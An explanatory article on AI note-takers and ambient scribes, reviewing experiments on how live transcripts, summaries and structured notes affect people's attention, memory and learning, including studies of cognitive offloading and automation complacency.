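# Real-time AI note-taking and attention: why people stop attending to the conversation, and how interface design can help

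## What does an AI note-taker produce, and what is the person meant to be doing meanwhile?

An AI note-taker is a program or small device that records people talking, turns the speech into text and condenses the text into notes. People use them in work meetings, lectures, research interviews and medical consultations. In medicine, the tool is usually called an ambient scribe, and it drafts the written record of the consultation. An AI note-taker may produce a word-for-word transcript, a few lines of summary, or a page of notes with headings and a list of who has promised to do what. Some tools show this text on screen during the conversation, and others only when it ends.

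In all these settings, the person's main task is something other than making a record. The student is there to follow the lecture, the interviewer to ask a good next question, and the doctor to treat the patient. The usual argument for AI note-takers is that they free people to do that task. ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026) lists saving time and improving participation as the purposes of the tools. PYMNTS's *Your AI Notetaker Would Like a Word* (2026) attributes their spread to people who would rather join in a conversation than spend 45 minutes typing minutes that nobody reads. The benefit depends on people giving the conversation the attention they no longer need for writing, and they may not. Someone who knows that a full record is coming has less reason to listen, and if new text is scrolling past, they may read that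 instead.

### From speech to notes

Speech recognition software first converts the audio into a written transcript, and many tools also mark who is speaking. A large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then summarizes the transcript. Given a longer stretch of transcript, the model can group the material by topic, add headings and pick out decisions and follow-up tasks. Because the model works from the transcript, a name that the speech recognition gets wrong will often be wrong in the summary too.

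These steps need different amounts of speech, which limits how early each kind of output can appear. Software can display a word moments after the speaker says it, but it cannot summarise a remark until the speaker has more or less finished, or sensibly choose headings until after several remarks.

| Output | What it contains | When it can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Live transcript | Everything people say, false starts included | Word by word, or in blocks after each speaker's turn |
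| Rolling summary | A short digest of the latest remarks | Every few seconds, or after each turn |
| Structured notes | Headings and bullet points, arranged by topic | Every minute or two |
| Final recap | Key points, decisions and tasks from the whole session | From seconds after the end |

In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built three versions of a note-taking tool for an experiment with lecture videos. One version posts a block of transcript each time a speaker finishes a turn. Another posts a summary of each turn. The most automated version posts a block of structured notes every minute or two, roughly as commercial services do. In all three, people keep their own document and can drag the AI text into it. The transcript does not appear word by word, so how people used it may not reflect how they would use live captions that do.

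Transcripts, rolling summaries and structured notes are live output when they appear during the session. Deferred output is text the tool holds back until a pause or until everyone has finished. ABC News describes a recap and a to-do list that arrive seconds after an hour-long video call. The delay can be much longer with the portable recorders PYMNTS describes, which record without a connection and upload the audio later. Text cannot draw anyone's eye before it appears, but a person who expects it may still listen differently.

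### How many people use one

Estimates of how many workers use AI to take meeting notes vary widely with the pollster and the question. In a survey by Software Finder, an online software directory, 19% of workers frequently used AI to generate meeting notes. The share was 26% among hybrid workers and 13% among those who worked in person. Polling by Gallup suggests a much lower number. Voronoi, a site that publishes data charts, gives Gallup's figure for meeting assistants and transcription tools as 12%, but only among workers who already use AI. Those workers made up 40% to 45% of US employees in mid-2025, according to Kemp's Gallup report *AI Use at Work Rises*, so the 12% amounts to about one employee in twenty. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs by the second quarter of 2026, so the share using these tools has probably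 risen since.

These surveys count the people who run a tool, but more people attend meetings where one is used, because a single tool records everyone present.

Adoption is further along among doctors. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 28% of US physicians used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, a category wider than ambient scribes, up from 21% in 2024. Doximity, which sells its own products to doctors, asked more directly about voice-based documentation and found that 29% used it in January 2026, up from 20% the previous April. The evidence for students is only a rough indication. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 38% of 1,054 UK undergraduates had used AI for summarising, note-taking or quizzing textbooks, and 18% for speech-to-text such as automatic captions. Students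 could have chosen either answer without ever having used an AI note-taker in a lecture. None of these figures separates live output from deferred output, so we don't know how many people have AI text in front of them while someone is talking.

### What notes are for

Education researchers distinguish two uses of notes, encoding and storage, and Chen and colleagues build on this distinction. Encoding is what a person learns by making the notes, because writing something down requires them to pay attention, pick out what matters and organize it. A student keeps this benefit even if she loses her notebook. Storage is the value of having the notes to consult afterwards, which is the only benefit a student gets from copying a friend's notes.

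An AI note-taker misses little, doesn't tire, and produces text that is still legible a month later, so its notes can easily be a better record than what most people write by hand. But if the AI selects, phrases and orders the material, the person doesn't do the work that would have helped them remember it. Something similar happens without AI when students share note-taking. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups produced better notes than individuals, but members relied on what their peers had written and understood and retained less themselves.

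But the writing that helps encoding also takes attention, and a fast, dense lecture may leave little to spare. Students who try to write down every word make this worse, because transcribing leaves them less attention for understanding. An AI tool that took over only the transcribing could in principle help with encoding as well as storage. How much weaker encoding matters also depends on the person's main task. It directly harms a student, whose task is to learn, but may matter little to a manager who just needs a list of who will do what by Friday.

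### What writing by hand already costs

*Meeting Bridges* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt that people without an AI note-taker listen with full attention. The paper is about what people do with information from online meetings once the meeting is over. The researchers interviewed 13 people who often met remotely, nearly half of them PhD students, and then surveyed 198 US workers from a wider range of jobs. They asked about small-group meetings such as project updates and feedback sessions.

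Note-taking was common among those surveyed, with 79% keeping track of meetings in paper notes and 71% in digital ones. Of the people who took notes, 82.9% wrote them personally in some or many of their meetings. Many could not keep up, and 74% said they often or always had to write in short phrases or incomplete sentences. One interviewee described the resulting notes as random words that other readers could not always follow.

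The evidence that writing notes gets in the way of the meeting comes from the interviews. One person typed while others were talking, and sometimes while talking themselves. Another called note-taking "cognitively demanding" because it meant switching between programs and between trains of thought. Wang and colleagues conclude that it often distracted people from taking part. This is plausible and fits the older research on lectures. But the survey measured only how many people write notes, not how much attention they lose by doing so, and nobody observed them in a meeting, so the study gives no size for the effect.

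People in the study could already avoid writing notes by recording the meeting. Recording takes little effort at the time, but reviewing the recording later takes much more. While 80% went back to at least some of their notes, only 39% went back to at least some of their recordings, and one interviewee found that reviewing an hour's meeting took almost another hour. Another problem was that automatic transcripts, which one interviewee found too long and hard to read, garbled foreign names and technical terms. In a design review, they captured phrases like "move that there" but not what people were pointing at. Recording could also affect the conversation, as 83 of the 198 respondents agreed that people might hesitate to speak up. AI summaries remove much of the work of reviewing a recording, which makes it both more reasonable and more tempting to leave the record to the machine.

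So an AI note-taker should usually be compared with a person who is scribbling fragments and half listening. That person may well listen better if they stop writing and glance at a summary now and then. But in the same survey, 63.8% of people who used notes did so in most or almost all of their meetings, and the rest did so less often. If someone turns on an AI note-taker in a meeting where they would have written nothing, it replaces no distraction, and any attention it takes is lost from the conversation.

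### Leaving things to the machine

Four terms describe what can happen when a person hands part of this work to a tool, and people often use them loosely.

Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid, such as a handwritten to-do list, to spare one's own memory or thought. There is nothing inherently wrong with it. One person Wang and colleagues interviewed kept a recording as backup to "relax a little bit in my note-taking", which is also offloading and may be sensible.

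Over-reliance means leaving to an automated system something that the person still needed to do or check. In a *Fortune* article on the Software Finder survey, Lazarus (2025) reports that three in ten respondents had skipped a meeting and counted on AI to take notes. This was over-reliance for anyone whose objection or expertise the meeting needed, because they could read what the others decided but couldn't contribute to the discussion. Skipping may have been a good use of time for someone invited out of politeness.

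Automation complacency means paying too little attention to a task or system because automation seems to be handling it. For example, a manager who sees that the transcript is running might let her mind wander during the budget discussion and miss the point where she would have objected.

Automation bias means accepting a system's output instead of checking it or using one's own judgement. PYMNTS jokes about a summary in which "John" has apparently agreed to lead six projects by Friday. John's colleagues would show automation bias if they were in the room, heard him agree to no such thing, and assigned him the projects anyway because the summary lists them.

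Complacency concerns attention, and it can lead to bias, which concerns what a person accepts as true. The manager who stopped paying attention during the budget discussion has no memory of it to check the summary against, so she is less likely to notice a wrong figure.

### Trusting the record and tending it

A person using an AI note-taker may stop following the conversation for two different reasons. One is that they expect to have everything in writing later, so they let themselves stop listening. This is automation complacency, and it could happen without any text on a screen, even with a recorder in a jacket pocket.

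Or they may correct the notes during the conversation. They read the text as it appears, notice a misspelt name or a clumsy heading, and fix it while the speaker moves on to something else. Editing pressure is the felt need to do this. It depends on live output but does not require much trust in the tool, since a person who doubts the tool has more reason to check it.

Relying on the record and tending the notes call for different remedies, and some remedies may work against each other. A more accurate tool gives people less to correct but more reason to stop listening. Withholding all the text until the end keeps people from tending it during the conversation, but they still expect a record. The two problems are also easy to confuse. If people with AI notes do badly on a test of what the speaker said, they may have been daydreaming or correcting headings, and the score alone can't show which.

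## Do students understand a lecture less well when AI writes the notes?

The most direct evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' experiment, which compared three versions of a note-taking tool. Students understood a short lecture best when the AI gave them rolling summaries and worst when it gave them structured notes. The difference was large, but only 30 students took part, and none watched a lecture without AI. So there is fair evidence that some AI notes are worse for understanding than others, but much less evidence on whether students would understand more if they took notes by hand.

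Chen and colleagues built the experiment around what education researchers call the assistance dilemma, the problem of deciding how much to help a learner. If an algebra program shows the next step whenever a pupil hesitates, she learns little because she never works one out herself, but if it never helps, she may get stuck and learn nothing. According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, an explainer from a US research centre on learning, the right amount of help depends on the goal of the lesson and what the student already knows. In note-taking, the AI helps by selecting, phrasing and ordering the material in the student's place.

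### How the experiment worked

The 30 students came from the University of Michigan and ranged from second-year undergraduates to PhD students. All had said they found note-taking difficult. Each student watched three lecture videos on a large display in a study room, without being able to replay them, and took notes on their own computer, using a different version of the tool for each video. The same instructor gave all three lectures, which lasted about nine minutes each and covered how large language models can help with decisions, why they make things up, and how to choose one. The researchers varied the order of the versions for each student so that practice or tiredness would not favour any one version.

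AI text appeared automatically in a panel to the left of the student's own document. New summaries appeared about every 15 seconds, and new structured notes every minute or two. The transcript appeared word by word, like captions, and the tool then grouped the words into blocks. When a student added an AI note to the document, a button beside the note opened the part of the transcript it came from.

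Students who had missed something could also type a search for a topic, or select a phrase in their notes and ask the tool to collect what the lecturer said about it afterward. But they typed a search only about once every two lectures, so the study mostly tested text that appeared automatically.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write the summaries and structured notes in advance, whereas a commercial tool would write them live. They checked the notes against the lectures and set them to appear at fixed times. This made the comparison fair, because every student saw the same text, but it also removed the mistakes that real tools make. Someone using a real tool might trust it less, or spend more of the lecture correcting its notes.

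After each video, students had one minute to tidy their notes. They then had five minutes for a closed-book test of two multiple-choice and three open questions, with up to four points for each open answer, and another five minutes to revise their answers using their notes. The closed-book score mainly reflects encoding, and the revised score also reflects the benefit of storage.

### What the students scored

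| Average per lecture | Live transcript | Rolling summaries | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book score | about 11.9 | 13.88 | 10.28 |
| Score after revising with notes | about 13.3 | 15.29 | 12.12 |
| Pieces of AI text the student inserted | 1.1 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Share of those pieces the student changed | 26% | 40% | 8% |
| Self-rated engagement (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 4.77 | 4.33 |
| Self-rated mental effort (1 to 9) | 5.17 | 4.53 | 4.60 |

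The two transcript scores in the table are derived from the differences between versions that Chen and colleagues report. On the closed-book test, students scored 3.6 points higher with summaries than with structured notes, nearly the value of a whole open question. That gap is more than one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, and few changes to teaching have an effect that large. In the researchers' statistical model, the gap is 3 points or more for each of the three lectures, so it does not depend on one unusual video.

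The evidence on the transcript is weaker. Chen and colleagues report that students scored 2.7 points more with the transcript than with structured notes, a barely statistically significant difference. But their model lets the effect differ between videos, and the 2.7 applies only to the first video. The estimate is about 0.5 points for the second and 1.7 for the third. Students may well learn a little more with a transcript than with structured notes, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

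The scores also don't fall steadily as the AI does more. Students did about two points worse with the transcript, which left all the selecting and phrasing to them, than with summaries. Several explained that the spoken text was hard to read and that they had to keep switching between deciphering it, editing their notes and listening to the lecturer. Students who already struggle with notes may need help with some of that work to have any attention left for the content. This fits the assistance dilemma better than the paper's title, *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*.

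Students with structured notes still scored lower than the others, even after opening their notes. This surprised Chen and colleagues, because structured notes had seemed better for revision, and most students they interviewed agreed. The researchers suggest that AI-written notes are harder to make sense of later because the student did not do the thinking behind them. One student's account supports this. The student had counted on the notes during the test but then couldn't remember where anything was.

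The scores give this explanation little support, though. With the notes open, students gained about 1.8 points in the structured-notes version and about 1.4 in each of the others. So the structured notes helped at least as much as the others for looking things up, although students who start lower also have more room to gain. But five minutes with the notes didn't make up for what students had missed during the lecture. Five minutes was also rather short for the documents from that version, which averaged about 300 words, compared with 170 with summaries. A student preparing for an exam over several evenings might get more out of them.

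### Whether attention fell

Chen and colleagues did not measure attention directly, such as by tracking where students looked or stopping the video to ask what they were thinking about. They treat the test score as a signal of engagement, but a student can score badly while trying hard.

Students did rate their engagement and mental effort afterwards, and neither rating differed significantly between versions. These ratings are inconclusive because people don't always notice their minds wandering, and with 30 students a modest difference could easily go undetected. Still, if the paper's claim is that students felt less engaged or tried less hard with structured notes, its own survey does not support it.

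The interviews offer some support. One student admitted to "zoning out" at times with the structured notes, despite knowing that the topic needed full attention. The student who couldn't find things in the notes described "some sort of disconnection". These remarks are believable, and are what one would expect if people relax because they know they will get a complete record. But they come from very few people, and the researchers do not say how many others had the same experience.

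The stronger evidence comes from how students edited the text. They changed 40% of the summaries they inserted but only 8% of the pieces of structured notes. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that students worked actively with the summaries and accepted the structured notes more passively, but the difference could have other causes. Structured notes arrived already organised, so they may have needed less work. The researchers also compared only the AI's original text with the student's final version, so they missed any moving or deleting along the way. Rewording a summary might help students learn, or it might just be something they do when they are already following the lecture.

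People may stop listening because they trust the AI's record or because they are busy correcting it. With structured notes, students changed fewer than one piece of text per lecture on average, so correcting is unlikely to explain their low scores, at least with AI text that the researchers had already checked. Students may still have lost time reading it. In the version with the highest scores, they changed about three and a half pieces per lecture, so students can evidently do some editing and still follow a lecture, at least when the pieces are short.

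Students also kept writing when they had structured notes. They typed about 94 words of their own per lecture, against 87 with summaries and 110 with the transcript, and these differences were not significant. Ten of the 30 ignored the structured notes and wrote everything themselves, while eight used only AI text. Chen and colleagues don't report these two groups' scores separately, although they would be very useful. If the ten writers did as badly as the rest, the panel itself was probably distracting them. If they did well, the problem more likely came from letting the AI do the writing. But groups of ten and eight would be small for such a comparison.

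### What else differed between the versions

Chen and colleagues describe the versions as three levels of AI assistance, but the versions differed in more than one way. Structured notes were more abstract than summaries, because the AI had grouped several remarks and put them in order. They also appeared later and in longer blocks. Any of these differences could have lowered the scores.

The summaries and the structured notes differed in delay and length. A summary arrives within about 15 seconds, so the student can check it against a fresh memory. Structured notes might cover a point from a minute and a half ago, so she has to return to that point while the lecturer has moved on to another, and she has more to read. One student complained that "everything was displayed in a giant chunk", which made it hard to fit into personal notes. If delay and length explain the result, the remedy could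 be shorter and quicker AI text, with the AI doing just as much of the thinking as before. On the researchers' explanation, the student needs to do more of the organising. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because no version offered short, prompt structured notes or long, late summaries.

The questions may also have favoured the summaries. Chen and colleagues say that each summary usually matched a single fact or definition, and that this kind of support works particularly well for factual knowledge. The test had five questions on a nine-minute lecture, so a student who had picked out the right facts would do well. A test of how the parts of a long argument fit together might favour notes with headings, but nobody has tried one.

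A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison with students who had no AI. Chen and colleagues left it out because students could ignore the AI text or shrink the panel and take their own notes. But a student who ignores the panel still knows it is there, and may rely on the record without looking at it.

### AI notes compared with the student's own

AI notes need to be compared both with students' own notes and with no notes, because some students would otherwise write notes and others would just watch. Therriault (2025), in a poster from the University of Florida, reports that students who took notes of any type did better in an exam than students who only watched a lecture. Differences in writing or typing speed did not explain the result. So AI notes could easily be worse for learning than one's own notes and better than none. The students in the Michigan experiment had trouble taking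 notes, so they probably had less to lose by handing over the work than fluent note-takers would.

A much larger experiment compared students' own notes with AI help, but for reading rather than lectures. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking on Reading Comprehension and Memory*, worked with 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven schools in England and analysed the results of 344. Each pupil studied two history passages of just under 400 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. All studied one passage with a chatbot that could explain or summarise it. For the other passage, one group took notes without AI and the other used both the chatbot and a notepad. The pupils did not know that a test would follow three days later.

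Pupils remembered and understood more of a passage after taking notes than after using the chatbot. With notes, they averaged 10.8 out of 20 on factual questions and 4.9 out of 12 on questions that required them to connect ideas, compared with 8.8 and 4.0 with the chatbot. In the other group, adding notes to the chatbot helped much less, raising the average from about 9.0 to 9.7 on factual questions and from 3.8 to 4.1 on connecting ideas. Pupils with notes alone spent slightly longer on the passage than those with only the chatbot, but time spent did not predict scores.

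Part of the reason may be that many pupils with both tools wrote little of their notes themselves. In about a quarter of this group's notepads, more than 70% of the three-word sequences also appeared in the chatbot's answers, and in one in six, more than 90% did. These pupils resemble the students in Michigan who dragged structured notes into their documents without editing them. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest blocking the paste function, or having pupils put the chatbot away before they take notes, but they haven't tested either.

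The school experiment had more than ten times as many participants as the lecture experiment, and it added a delayed test and a condition in which people worked without AI. It is the better experiment in these respects, but it is less relevant to lectures. Pupils could reread any sentence of the passage, whereas someone who misses a remark in a lecture has lost it. The chatbot also produced text only when pupils asked it something, so no text arrived while they were trying to attend to anything else. It ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much less capable model than those students have now. Hofman, one of the researchers who ran the experiment, points out in *How note-taking and AI reading aids could work together to support learning* that pupils often asked the chatbot about things beyond the text, such as Mandela's life story. The test covered only the passage, so it did not measure what they learned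 that way.

Other evidence suggests that access to AI does not in itself make people learn less. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it. Only some were allowed to use AI. On a test immediately afterwards, taken without AI, those students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead.

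Contractor and Reyes note that the school experiment compared AI with an active way of studying, and this may account for much of the disagreement. A chatbot can help more than what students ordinarily do and still help less than taking notes. The undergraduates with access to AI also used the time they saved, spending 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. In a lecture, the speaker sets the pace, so a student who writes less can only listen more closely, read what is on the screen or drift off. How students used the AI also seemed to matter. Those who mostly asked for explanations kept their gains on the knowledge test, while those who mostly had it draft text lost their improvement in essay quality once the AI was gone. But students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

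*Enhancing Learning Efficiency and Ergonomic Well-Being* (Hur, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the choice students face, because this small experiment compared a commercial AI note-taker with handwriting. Eleven students watched three videos of about 15 minutes each. They wrote notes on paper for one video, wrote on a tablet with a stylus for another, and used Otter.ai, which generates notes from the audio, for the third. They took a quiz immediately after each video and another 24 hours later.

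Scores on the immediate quiz did not differ significantly, averaging 14.6 for handwriting, 14.1 for Otter.ai and 13.9 for the stylus. After 24 hours, the averages were 12.3 for handwriting, 12.7 for Otter.ai and 10.3 for the stylus, and only the difference between Otter.ai and the stylus was significant. With 11 people, the study could have missed even a fairly large difference between Otter.ai and handwriting, so it doesn't show that AI notes are better than handwriting or as good. Hur and colleagues suggest that the AI spared mental resources that then helped memory, but this doesn't explain why handwriting, which students found the most frustrating of the three, did about as well. They also don't say whether students watched the Otter.ai notes appear during the video, or whether students could read their notes before the second quiz. If students could read them, the later scores partly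 reflect how good the notes were to study from.

Still, the result is a reason to hesitate before telling students that AI notes harm learning. Even in the Michigan experiment, the version with the best scores used AI to summarize every speaking turn.

### What students prefer

Chen and colleagues conclude that students preferred structured notes even though they learned least from them, but the ratings show this preference only over the transcript. On scales from 1 to 7, students rated the quality of structured notes at 5.2 and the transcript at 4.2, and their inclination to use each in future at 5.3 and 4.2. None of the usability ratings differed significantly between structured notes and summaries. For covering the important topics, for instance, structured notes got 5.5 and summaries 5.3.

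The interviews are mixed too. Some students found the structured notes clear, well organised and easy to search. Others preferred to keep their own, and several said it depended on the purpose. One said, "If I want to understand something, I like having the summary," while another wanted structured notes for a course with a lot of revision. This distinction is sensible and close to the one between encoding and storage.

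When asked whether reading the AI notes had improved their understanding, students gave structured notes 5.2 and summaries 4.8, which is not a significant difference. Yet their closed-book scores were 3.6 points higher with summaries. The ratings suggest that students didn't notice that structured notes served them worst, which is perhaps more worrying than if they had clearly preferred them.

The pupils in the school experiment misjudged their learning in a similar way. They rated the chatbot as more helpful than taking notes, but did worse with it. Kreijkes and colleagues write that most pupils preferred the chatbot, though the figures were 42% for the chatbot and 27% for notes, with the rest undecided or indifferent. The researchers suggest that pupils undervalue effort that makes studying harder but helps them remember. If so, developers will learn little about which notes help students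 learn by asking them which notes they like.

### How close this comes to a real lecture

None of these experiments showed students AI text while a lecturer was speaking in the room. Chen and colleagues came closest, with recorded speech that students heard once and could not stop. Hur and colleagues also used recorded speech. The school pupils read passages, and the undergraduates in the essay experiment worked from readings and the web. A real lecture lasts longer than nine or fifteen minutes, so students' attention has more time to wander, and they may have an exam to worry about.

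In *Learning Tools Using ChatGPT in the Biochemistry Class* (2025), Roman, Simaitis and colleagues studied AI notes from a real lecture. One of the researchers transcribed a 20-minute biochemistry lecture, corrected the transcript and had ChatGPT turn it into a summary, an outline and a set of notes. Students received these after the lecture to prepare for a quiz, so the output was deferred. The 21 students who answered a survey rated the usefulness of the AI notes at an average of 4.1 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for their own class notes. Opinions on the AI notes were sharply divided. Roman and colleagues did not compare how well students understood the lecture with and without the AI notes.

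No replication of the Michigan experiment seems to have appeared. *Should I Let Artificial Intelligence Take Notes for Me?* (Andreychik and Schmidt, 2026) is a conference presentation of an experiment on whether AI-assisted note-taking helps students learn, but the conference's listing gives no results. A repeat of the Michigan experiment would probably find a gap smaller than 3.6 points, because small experiments that find a difference tend to overstate it.

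## Why do people stop listening when they expect a record?

Suppose an engineer joins an hour-long planning meeting and sees the AI note-taker running. She expects to have everything in writing afterwards, so missing a few minutes doesn't seem to matter much, and she makes less effort to take in what people are saying. When she hears a deadline, she doesn't repeat it to herself or ask whether it is realistic. She may think she followed the meeting well until a colleague asks the next morning what she thought of the plan and she finds she has little to say.

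Psychologists have tested parts of the process by letting people save some material, leading them to expect to have it later, and then taking it away. These experiments show fairly clearly that people remember less of what they expect to keep. The evidence is much weaker for conversation, because the experiments usually use lists of words.

### Lists that people expected to keep

In the experiment closest to a lecture, Kelly and Risko (2019), in *Offloading memory*, played students spoken lists of 20 words, one word every few seconds, and had them write each word down. The students then put the paper in a folder and typed all the words they could. For the first three lists they could open the folder, which taught them to trust it. For the fourth list, nobody could open it. The researchers told half the students this before the list and the other half only after they had written it down, so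 the groups differed only in what they expected while listening.

In one experiment, 64 students recalled 49% of the words when they had been warned that they couldn't use their paper, and 36% when they expected to use it. A repeat with another 64 students gave 51% and 35%. Students wrote down more than 99% of the words, so they had heard nearly all the words they later forgot.

The gap was widest at the start of the list. In the first experiment, 77% of the students who were warned recalled the first word, compared with 42% of the others. People usually remember the start of a list well, probably because they keep repeating those words to themselves as more arrive. The students who trusted their paper seem not to have done this. But they did no worse at the end of the list, and with both experiments combined, they recalled more of the last two words than the warned students. If conversation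 works the same way, someone relying on an AI note-taker could forget most of the first half hour and still respond sensibly to the latest remark, without anyone noticing.

Kelly and Risko (2022, *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability*) tested whether people try less by running a similar experiment online. This time people read each word on a screen, typed it, and moved on when they were ready. The experiment had 90 people, and a repeat had 110.

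| | Expected to keep the list | Knew they would lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Words recalled, first experiment | 24% | 47% |
| Words recalled, repeat | 26% | 43% |
| Reported a memory strategy, first experiment | 40% | 82% |
| Reported a memory strategy, repeat | 27% | 55% |

People who knew they would lose the list also slowed down, spending half a second to a second longer on each word than on the previous list, while the others kept the same pace. So people seem to try less when they expect a record, but this explains only part of what they forget. In Kelly and Risko's analysis, the change in study time accounted for about a quarter of the effect, and the use of a strategy, such as making the words into a story, for about 40%. Both measures are rough. For instance, people reported their strategies after the test, when they already had some idea how badly they had done.

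Kelly and Risko suggest that people who unexpectedly lose their list may also be too startled or worried to recall what they do know. If so, these experiments make it look as if people took in less than they did, and someone who gets the promised notes wouldn't have that shock. But people in the experiments also had to write or type every word, so they gave each word at least a little attention. People using an AI note-taker don't have to write anything, so they could make even less effort. It's hard to say which of these differences matters more. A conversation may also hold people's attention better than a list of words, because it's more interesting and someone may ask them a question.

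### Keeping the outline and losing the details

An engineer who forgot the figures but remembered what the meeting was about might have made a reasonable trade-off. Eskritt and Ma (2014), in *Intentional forgetting*, found something like this among 91 students preparing to play Concentration, a game in which players turn over cards to find matching pairs. Half the students made notes on where the 32 cards lay, and the other half studied the cards for the same length of time. The researchers then took the notes away without warning.

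Both groups remembered the pictures on the cards about equally well, but the note-takers remembered fewer of the locations. Three-quarters of the note-takers had drawn the cards in a grid, so they must have attended to the locations long enough to record them. Eskritt and Ma think the students kept the pictures in mind because they needed them to use their notes, and let themselves forget the locations. They also acknowledge another possible explanation, that people are simply very good at remembering pictures.

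Researchers disagree about whether people who expect a record still remember the gist. Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, describe two earlier studies in which people saved short lists of related words. Those who expected to keep the list forgot more of the words but still remembered the theme. Magen and Tomer-Offen got a different result when they used a longer list of 48 words from eight categories, in mixed order. In two runs of the experiment, with 40 students each, those who expected to keep the list remembered fewer words and fewer categories, and were less likely to recall related words together.

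Students who expected to keep the list also had more false memories. In the first experiment, they wrongly recognised 20% of the words that had not been on the list, compared with 11% for students who knew they would lose it. Magen and Tomer-Offen suggest that a short list on one theme leaves a stronger impression than a long, jumbled one. By the same reasoning, a person relying on the record might retain the gist of a talk on one subject, but not of a meeting that moved between eight unrelated agenda items. This is a guess, though, because nobody in these experiments had to follow an argument.

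### Photographs in a museum

A camera is more like an AI note-taker than a pen is, because it makes a record with almost no effort from the person using it. In *Point-and-Shoot Memories*, Henkel (2013) sent people on a guided tour of an art museum and told them to photograph some objects and only look at others. They remembered fewer of the objects they had photographed, and fewer details about them, than of the objects they had only looked at.

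Live Science's *Want to Remember Your Museum Visit?* describes the second experiment, in which each student looked at nine objects, photographed another nine whole, and zoomed in to photograph a detail of nine more, such as a statue's feet. Photographing the whole object again weakened memory, but zooming in did not. So making a record doesn't have to harm memory. Perhaps zooming in made the students look at the object more carefully.

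It's less clear that trust in the photograph caused the loss. Handling a camera also takes attention, and an AI note-taker that runs by itself wouldn't cause that distraction. The students also photographed what Henkel told them to. In the Association for Psychological Science's *No Pictures, Please*, Henkel points out that people normally photograph things that matter to them, which might change what they remember. Henkel adds that photographs can help memory if people look at them again, but that the number of pictures discourages many people from doing so.

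### Whether people notice what they have missed

People might correct for the loss if they noticed it. In the last of five experiments in *Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?*, Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues (2025) asked 118 people to predict their scores. Each person studied one list of words they expected to keep and another they knew they would lose, then tried to pick out the words they had seen from a mix of old and new ones. They recognised 75% of the words from the list they expected to keep and 81% from the other, but predicted almost the same overall accuracy for both lists, 50% and 52% respectively.

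People predicted a lower score for whichever test came second, which largely cancelled out any difference between the lists, so the averages don't establish that people failed to notice they remembered less. Kelly and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people had to recall words without prompts, and there they did expect to do worse after losing a list they had counted on. People may well realise that they remember little once someone takes the record away and announces a test, but nothing in a meeting forces them to find out. Some do notice anyway, like the student in the Michigan lecture experiment who admitted to zoning out.

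Expecting to keep the list also lowered recognition much less than recall, by about 0.28 standard deviations across the five experiments, whereas the effect on recall is often 0.8 or more. A recap gives its reader plenty of prompts, so much of the meeting may come back to her. She would have more trouble objecting to the decision during the meeting, or explaining it to a client later without the recap.

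### Where the spared attention goes

If people put less effort into remembering one thing, they can put more into something else. Stone and Storm, in *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, tested this in three experiments and found that saving one computer file could help people learn the contents of the next, because they no longer had to keep the first in mind. Eskritt and Ma reported a compatible result. Students who took notes while playing Concentration repeatedly showed no sign of confusing the current layout with earlier ones.

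In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) looked more directly at what people think about. They gave 320 students a long series of letter strings and asked whether each was a word. The students also had to remember to press the space bar when a cue word such as "dune" appeared, then type the word paired with it. Some students got on-screen reminders of the pairs. Before any of the cue words appeared, the researchers stopped the students several times to ask what was on their minds.

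In the first session, students who expected reminders thought about the errand about as often as those with no reminders. By the second session, they had seen the reminders work. Students who were now certain they would get reminders were thinking about the errand at only about 15% of the checks, compared with 40% for students without reminders. They were thinking about the word task at about 75% of the checks, compared with 50%, and didn't daydream more than the others. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes an AI note-taker will free people to concentrate.

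When the reminders unexpectedly failed to appear, students who had counted on them completed 15% of the errands, compared with 29% for those who had never had reminders. Dupre and Ball caution that the evidence for this difference is weak. The change between sessions also suggests that people need experience with a tool before they rely on it. The Michigan students used each version of their note-taker for only one short lecture, so people who have used one every day for months may rely on it more.

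The comparison with note-taking is limited because the reminders handled an errand separate from the word task, and the saved file was separate from the file people studied next. An AI note-taker records the same conversation the person is supposed to follow. An engineer who doesn't have to remember last month's costs can think harder about the proposal being discussed, but the notes will include the proposal too, so she has the same excuse to ignore it. The problem is worse for a student, because nearly everything in the recording is something he came to learn.

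### What pilots' automation adds

Much of the research on automation complacency comes from aviation. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system occasionally missed a fault, which people were supposed to catch. They missed far more of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between good and poor. They caught nearly all of the faults when watching the gauges was their only job.

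So people neglected the gauges when they had other things to do and the automation seemed dependable. Both conditions are common in meetings. A person with an unanswered email open has something else to do, and she has little reason to ignore it if her note-taker has worked well for months. Dupre and Ball's results on reminders fit this pattern too, because students who thought the reminders had only a 50% chance of appearing kept the errand in mind more than students who were certain the reminders would appear.

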